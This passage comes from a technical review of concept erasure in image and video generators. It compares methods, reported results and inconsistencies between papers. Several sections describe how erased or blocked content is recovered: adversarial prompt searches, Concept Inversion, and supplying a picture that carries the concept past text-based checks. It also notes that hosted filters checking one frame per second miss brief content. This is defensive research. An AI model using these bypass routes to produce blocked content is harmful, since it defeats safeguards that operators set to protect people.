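Chatthee and colleagues return to editing weights, but limit how far the edit can move a concept. Let s be the cosine similarity between two vectors. For an erased concept e, such as "cat", and a broader anchor g, such as "animal", their method minimizes two penalties:

push = max( s(W e, W₀ e) − m₁ , 0 )

pull = max( m₂ − s(W e, W₀ g) / s(W₀ e, W₀ g) , 0 )

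W₀ is the original key or value matrix and W is the edited one. The push penalty stops once the new output for "cat" is different enough from the old one. The pull penalty makes the new output keep a set share, m₂, of the old one's similarity to "animal". If that similarity was 0.5 and m₂ is 0.4, it must stay at 0.2 or higher. Without this limit, erasing cats might also damage what the model needs for other animals.

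Their October 2026 paper includes a preliminary test of erasing Barack Obama, Van Gogh and Mickey Mouse from FLUX. Automatic detectors found the erased concept in 1% of pictures with the new method, 33% with UCE and none with ESD. The new method scored 240 on a measure of how much the model's other pictures changed, compared with 268 for UCE and 1,512 for ESD. With only three concepts tested, the small difference from UCE on that measure means little, but the difference in erasure is large.

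For Z-Image, Chatthee and colleagues edited the layer that prepares the text for the image network. The results look successful, but they are shown only as pictures. The edit leaves the rest of the image network unchanged, so the objections to text-encoder edits also apply. Chatthee and colleagues acknowledge that concepts erased with their method may still be recoverable. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, a prompt search with access to the weights brought nudity back in 83% of attempts, and a learned embedding did so in 20%.

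### Generators built into language models

Some newer generators don't use diffusion. An autoregressive generator turns a picture into a sequence of tokens and predicts them one after another, much as a language model predicts words. In Janus-Pro, a downloadable model that can also answer questions about pictures, a language model does the predicting:

P(y | p) = Π P(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, p)

Here p is the prompt and each yᵢ is an image token, usually representing a small patch of the image. A separate decoder turns the finished sequence into pixels.

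Researchers have tested erasure on autoregressive image models, but much less than on diffusion models. In *EAR*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) began by adapting ESD to Janus-Pro. The adapted method badly damaged the images, and after it erased one word for a concept, a synonym still produced that concept. The researchers attribute this partly to training on individual patches, most of which are unrelated to the concept.

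The paper's own method retrains the language model's attention weights so that a prompt for the concept produces internal activity closer to that produced by a prompt for a substitute. It adds up the error over groups of neighboring patches and ignores groups with small errors, so that training concentrates on the relevant part of the picture. Its average removal rate was 79% for concepts including churches, Van Gogh's style and nudity.

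Zhou and colleagues also applied Uni-AdaVD to Switti, an autoregressive generator that takes in text through cross-attention. Nudity detections fell from 86 to 31 with Uni-AdaVD and to 48 with UCE. Switti has a separate text path, which Janus-Pro lacks, so we can infer little from this result about generators built into language models.

The formula for Janus-Pro suggests that a partial picture could also bring back a blocked concept in this model. Janus-Pro predicts each image token from the prompt and the earlier image tokens, so if those tokens already show a cat's ears, the most likely next ones may continue the cat. Researchers could test this by giving an edited model the first half of a cat picture and seeing how it completes the picture. They could also ask the model to identify a cat in a photograph. Developers may want it to keep that ability, which would require it to keep representing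 cats internally even if it could no longer draw them.

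## Whether the findings hold for video generators

A text-to-video generator works much like an image generator, except that it denoises all the frames of a clip together. Most of the routes described so far should therefore exist in video models too. Video also adds two more, because each frame can use information from the others and many services accept a starting picture as well as text.

### What the extra dimension changes

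In a video model the latent has a time dimension. Wan2.1, a downloadable generator, turns a clip of 81 frames into 21 latent frames. When an attention layer updates position i in frame f, it can read from other frames as well:

output(f, i) = Σ_g Σ_j a(f, i; g, j) · v(g, j)

g runs over the frames, j runs over the positions in each frame, a is the attention weight and v is the value. The terms in which g differs from f make up temporal attention. Older generators such as AnimateDiff add separate temporal attention layers to an existing image model. CogVideoX puts the text and all the frames into one sequence, which extends joint attention across time.

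Temporal attention keeps a cat the same color from one frame to the next, but it can also spread the remaining cat signal when an edit has only partly suppressed it. For example, if a position in frame 12 still has a cat signal of 0.5, and a position in frame 13 attends to it with a weight of 0.4, the position in frame 13 picks up a signal of 0.2, even if the text adds none.

Video prompts also tend to be longer. Ye, Cheng and colleagues (2025) note in *T2VUnlearning* that leading video systems use a language model by default to expand short prompts into detailed ones. When they erased "beagle dog" with training designed for images, the model still generated a beagle if the prompt also described the dog running on a lawn.

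### When a concept comes back later in the clip

*EraseAnything++* argues that a concept missing from the first frame can return in later ones through temporal attention. Its remedy for Open-Sora, a downloadable video model, has two stages. The first applies the full set of image-erasure losses to the opening frame, which serves as an anchor. The second applies them to the whole clip, including a penalty on attention to the concept's tokens that it averages over all T frames:

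L_attention = (1/T) Σ_t L_attention(t)

The paper measures the effect by taking clips in which a detector does not find the concept in the first tenth of the frames, then counting how many show it later. Nudity came back in 7.2% of these clips with both stages and in 23.6% without the second stage. For everyday objects, the figures were 6.7% and 24.4%.

Cleaning the first frame isn't enough to keep the concept out of later frames. Temporal attention may bring it back, but later frames could also have taken it straight from the text, because the version without the second stage had learned to suppress the concept only in the first frame, while the prompt still named it for every frame. Separating the two explanations would require blocking attention between frames in the edited model and checking whether the concept still returned.

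The paper also split its prompts by whether the original model showed the concept in the opening frame. Among clips that started clean under the full method, nudity reappeared in 6.3% for prompts where the original model had shown it from the start and in 9.0% for prompts where it had appeared later. The gap for objects was similar.

The method lowered the share of frames with detected nudity from 58.6% to 17.3% on detailed prompts. A classifier ranked the erased object first in 5.9% of frames, down from 78.4%, but still ranked it among the top five in 20.8%. Clips showed real movement almost as often as before (55.8%, compared with 57.6%). Loosening the limit on side effects reduced nudity further, to 14.3% of frames, but also lowered the share of clips with real movement to 48.7%.

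### Single frames that averages hide

A concept can also flash up in the middle of a clip. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *FADE*, measure this by subtracting a detector's average confidence over the clip from its highest confidence in any frame:

gap = max over frames − mean over frames

If the detector gives a 90% probability of a cat in one frame out of 20 and 0% in the others, the average across all frames is only 4.5%.

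FADE, the method in the paper, starts with a UCE-style edit to Wan2.1's cross-attention weights. It then trains a small adapter for each concept, whose strength can vary with the frame and the denoising step. One loss term covers only the k frames with the largest errors:

L_worst = (1/k) Σ δ_f, summed over those k frames

If 20 of the 21 latent frames have no error and one has an error of 2.1, the average over the clip is 0.1, while this term with k = 1 is 2.1. Training therefore concentrates on the frame where the concept appears.

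When Li and colleagues made the adapters treat every frame alike, average detection confidence for erased objects fell slightly, from 4.9% to 4.2%, but the gap between peak and average confidence rose from 2.7 to 8.5 points. Adding the gap to the average gives a peak of 7.6% for the full method and 12.7% for the simpler version, whose peak was therefore higher despite its lower average.

*CleanVideo* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter count, in which a clip fails if the detector finds the concept in any sampled frame. For objects on the smaller CogVideoX model, 59% of clips failed with the method VideoEraser and 31% with T2VUnlearning, although the paper's frame averages for the two were only 9.0% and 4.4%. Some of that difference must come from using different clips or a different detection rule, because the unedited model scored 73% on the any-frame count and 83.8% on the frame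 average. With the same clips and rule, the any-frame count cannot be lower than the frame average.

### Where the video methods act

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VideoEraser*, leave the weights alone. Their method masks each word of the prompt in turn to find those that bring it closest to the erased concept, and removes the concept's direction from their embeddings. It then changes the guidance at each step:

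guided prediction = ε(∅) + w · [(ε(p) − ε(∅)) − μ · (ε(e) − ε(∅))]

Here p is the adjusted prompt and e is the erased concept. If both would raise a number in the latent by 0.3, and μ is 0.8, the increase before multiplying by w falls from 0.3 to 0.06. The method computes μ from an average over all frames. Averaging helps keep the clip consistent, but a frame in which the concept is especially strong gets no extra correction.

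On AnimateDiff, the method erased objects and people more effectively than styles. Recognition of the five erased celebrities fell from 59.6% to 5.0%, while GPT-4o still identified the erased artist's style in 55% of cases, down from 93%. Recognition of celebrities the method was meant to preserve also fell, from 63.3% to 48.3%.

T2VUnlearning trains adapters placed after the attention layers. It modifies ESD's training target for video models that predict a velocity (the direction from noise toward a clean clip) instead of the noise. Ye and colleagues train on long, varied prompts so that the edit still works when a prompt adds context. To protect the rest of the scene, they use attention maps to confine the change to the region where the concept appears.

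CleanVideo changes the activity inside the transformer blocks. It sets the strength of each change by multiplying three values between 0 and 1, which depend mainly on the unfinished picture, the denoising step and the prompt. In *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur*, Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026) choose which layers to edit by how clearly each one separates the concept from everything else. Zhou and colleagues also apply Uni-AdaVD to video models. This method removes a concept from the text values during generation.

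Each row below gives one of a method's main results, as its developers reported it. The percentages aren't comparable between rows, because CleanVideo's nudity figure counts clips and the other two count frames.

| Method | Test | Before | After | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoEraser | Objects, AnimateDiff | 77.4% | 3.5% | Other objects recognized: 71.8% to 60.1% |
| T2VUnlearning | Nudity, HunyuanVideo | 78.1% | 12.7% | Score for ordinary objects: 88.6 to 87.0 |
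| EraseAnything++ | Nudity, Open-Sora | 58.6% | 17.3% | Clips with real movement: 57.6% to 55.8% |
| CleanVideo | Nudity, HunyuanVideo | 26.8% | 7.5% | Score for ordinary objects: 96.4 to 96.2 |
| FADE | Objects, Wan2.1 | 77.8% | 4.9% | Distance from real video (FVD, lower is better): 147 to 159 |

The results look less settled when different teams test the same method. The next table shows how often a classifier still recognized erased objects.

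| Tested by | Model | Objects erased | Unedited | VideoEraser | T2VUnlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | AnimateDiff | One at a time | 77.4% | 3.5% | Not tested |
| Liao and colleagues | CogVideoX-2B | One at a time | 83.8% | 9.0% | 4.4% |
| Liao and colleagues | CogVideoX-2B | Five together | 81.5% | 62.4% | 32.1% |
| Li and colleagues | Wan2.1 | All together | 77.8% | 15.5% | 65.7% |

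T2VUnlearning erased objects more effectively than VideoEraser on CogVideoX but much less effectively on Wan2.1. Both methods were much less effective on CogVideoX when erasing several objects together. Success in erasing one object from one model is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on several objects or in another model.

Some published comparisons also contain figures that are hard to explain. Liao and colleagues report rates for the unedited CogVideoX-2B that, for eight of the ten objects, are within a tenth of a point of those *VideoEraser* reports for AnimateDiff, a different model. *EraseAnything++* reports nudity rates for T2VUnlearning on Open-Sora that are identical to those Ye and colleagues measured on CogVideoX-2B. Two different models are unlikely to produce figures this close, so these papers' rankings of rival methods are weak evidence. Comparisons between versions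 of a single method, such as the one with and without the second stage, don't depend on those figures.

### Older edits on a video model

Li and colleagues also applied four image-erasure methods directly to Wan2.1. The classifier recognized the erased objects in 71.6% of frames after UCE, 66.4% after ESD-x, 63.5% after ESD-u and 54.0% after MACE, compared with 77.8% in the unedited model. All four methods made ordinary clips worse, raising FVD by 23% to 72%.

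These methods failed on Wan2.1 even when prompts used the concepts' own names, so there was little erasure for a recovery test to undo. One possible reason is Wan2.1's text encoder, which belongs to the T5 family and may spread a concept over more tokens than CLIP does. Missing cross-attention layers, which cause trouble in FLUX, can't explain the failure because Wan2.1 has those layers. The number of concepts doesn't fully explain UCE's failure either, since UCE worked well with ten celebrities in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

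### Erasing a concept by stopping the motion

A video model can also score well by producing clips in which little happens. *EraseAnything++* found that only 19.4% of Open-Sora's clips showed real movement with VideoEraser, compared with 57.6% without it. Some of the clips made with VideoEraser never showed the action in the prompt.

Common quality scores may not fall when a video loses its motion, and can even rise. VideoEraser got the highest score for smooth motion, 99.1, because its consecutive frames were nearly identical, with no jerks between them. Scores for subject consistency have the same weakness. A test of video erasure therefore needs to measure the amount of motion as well as its smoothness, and check that the requested action happens.

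### When the concept arrives in a picture

In image-to-video generation, a user supplies a picture and the model animates it. If cats are blocked, a user can supply a picture of a cat with the prompt "gentle movement, soft light". Prompt filters, text-encoder edits and edits that change only how the network reads text all miss the cat, because the prompt doesn't mention it. The picture also gives the network a much clearer cat than the half-finished latents that got past UCE in Stable Diffusion.

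Two of the newer methods could be weak here because they rely on the prompt to reveal the concept. FADE switches on an adapter according to the words in the prompt, so a prompt that doesn't suggest a cat would probably leave the cat adapter off. CleanVideo sets the strength of its correction by multiplying values for the picture, the denoising step and the prompt. If these were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.05, the product would be 0.036, so the method would make less than 4% of its full correction even though it had detected the cat. This design avoids damaging clips that don't contain the concept. Both methods were developed for text-to-video generation, and their main tests use text prompts.

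Measurements of attacks that use an input image come from ordinary generators and services, not from models with erased concepts. In *VPA-Guard*, Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) built 452 test cases in which the picture, rather than the text, conveys most of a harmful request. As judged by a vision-language model, the attacks succeeded 74.8% of the time on Google's Veo 3.1, 81.2% on Hailuo, 99.6% on Kling 2.6 and 100% on Wan 2.7.

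Like White Circle's figures for images, these rates aren't estimates for ordinary use, and operators may have changed their safeguards since the paper appeared in June. But rates this high suggest that checking the text and the picture separately misses a lot of what they mean together.

Sun and colleagues tried to block such attacks by comparing each request with 42 stored examples and giving the closest ones to the video model as warnings. This lowered the attacks' success rate from about 89% to 45% on average. It also led to refusals of 12.8% of harmless requests that used the same kind of picture.

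### What a hosted service can check

The operator of a hosted service can check the prompt, the uploaded picture and the finished clip, including its sound, as OpenAI does for Sora 2. An output filter is especially valuable in video because it can catch a blocked concept whether the concept came from the text, the starting picture or a neighboring frame.

But the filter has to check the right frames. A ten-second clip at 24 frames per second has 240 frames. If a cat is visible in six consecutive frames and the filter checks one frame per second, it has a one in four chance of checking a frame that shows the cat. Checking every frame would fix this but cause more false alarms. A filter that wrongly flags one in 1,000 frames without a cat would flag about 21% of cat-free clips of this length if its errors were independent. Neighboring frames look alike, so the errors would cluster and the true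 figure would be lower. An operator could reduce false alarms by requiring several flagged frames before blocking a clip, but a concept that appears only briefly would then get through.

### Recovery tests on video

Most of the robustness results for video erasure come from adversarial prompts, many of them designed for image models. Li and colleagues used four sets of such prompts to try to make Wan2.1 generate nudity. Success rates on the generated clips ranged from 52% to 93% for the unedited model, 12% to 42% with VideoEraser and 7% to 32% with FADE. Li and colleagues didn't try attacks aimed at the part of FADE that chooses the adapters.

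Liao and colleagues adapted two tests that use the model's internals, one of them Concept Inversion. They ran both on CogVideoX-2B with 100 prompts that tended to produce nudity in the original model, and counted the clips flagged as unsafe.

| Test | Unedited | VideoEraser | T2VUnlearning | CleanVideo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search over prompts | 47% | 31% | 27% | 22% |
| Concept Inversion | 61% | 42% | 33% | 28% |

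With 100 prompts, the five-point differences between the last two columns could be due to chance. But Concept Inversion was more effective than the prompt search against every method, as it usually was in Stable Diffusion. Even the best method stopped only about half of what the unedited model produced. These results are direct evidence that a concept can return in an edited video model, though they come from one model and one kind of content.

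The main experiments in *VideoEraser*, *FADE* and *CleanVideo* leave out several tests that were revealing for image models. They don't have the edited model finish a latent that the original model began, compute a starting latent from an existing clip, add noise during generation or steer the latent toward the concept. They also don't retrain the edited model on other material, which brought erased celebrities back after ESD. The case that erased concepts can be recovered from video models in these ways therefore rests on the similarity between video and image models.

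With some methods, a user who has the files could bring back a blocked concept without using the techniques from recovery tests. VideoEraser runs beside the model, so a user can run the model without it. CleanVideo adds a module to the model, and Liao and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't cover someone who removes it. FADE changes the attention weights, but it blends the edited weights with the originals in proportions that vary during denoising, so its files must also contain the originals.

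Researchers could use image-to-video generation as a simple test of the remaining question. They could give a model edited to erase cats a picture of a cat seen from behind, with a prompt that asks only for the camera to move around to the front. The picture shows the fur and tail but not the face, so a convincing face would have to come from the model. Running the same test on the unedited model would provide a baseline for how often it draws a convincing face.
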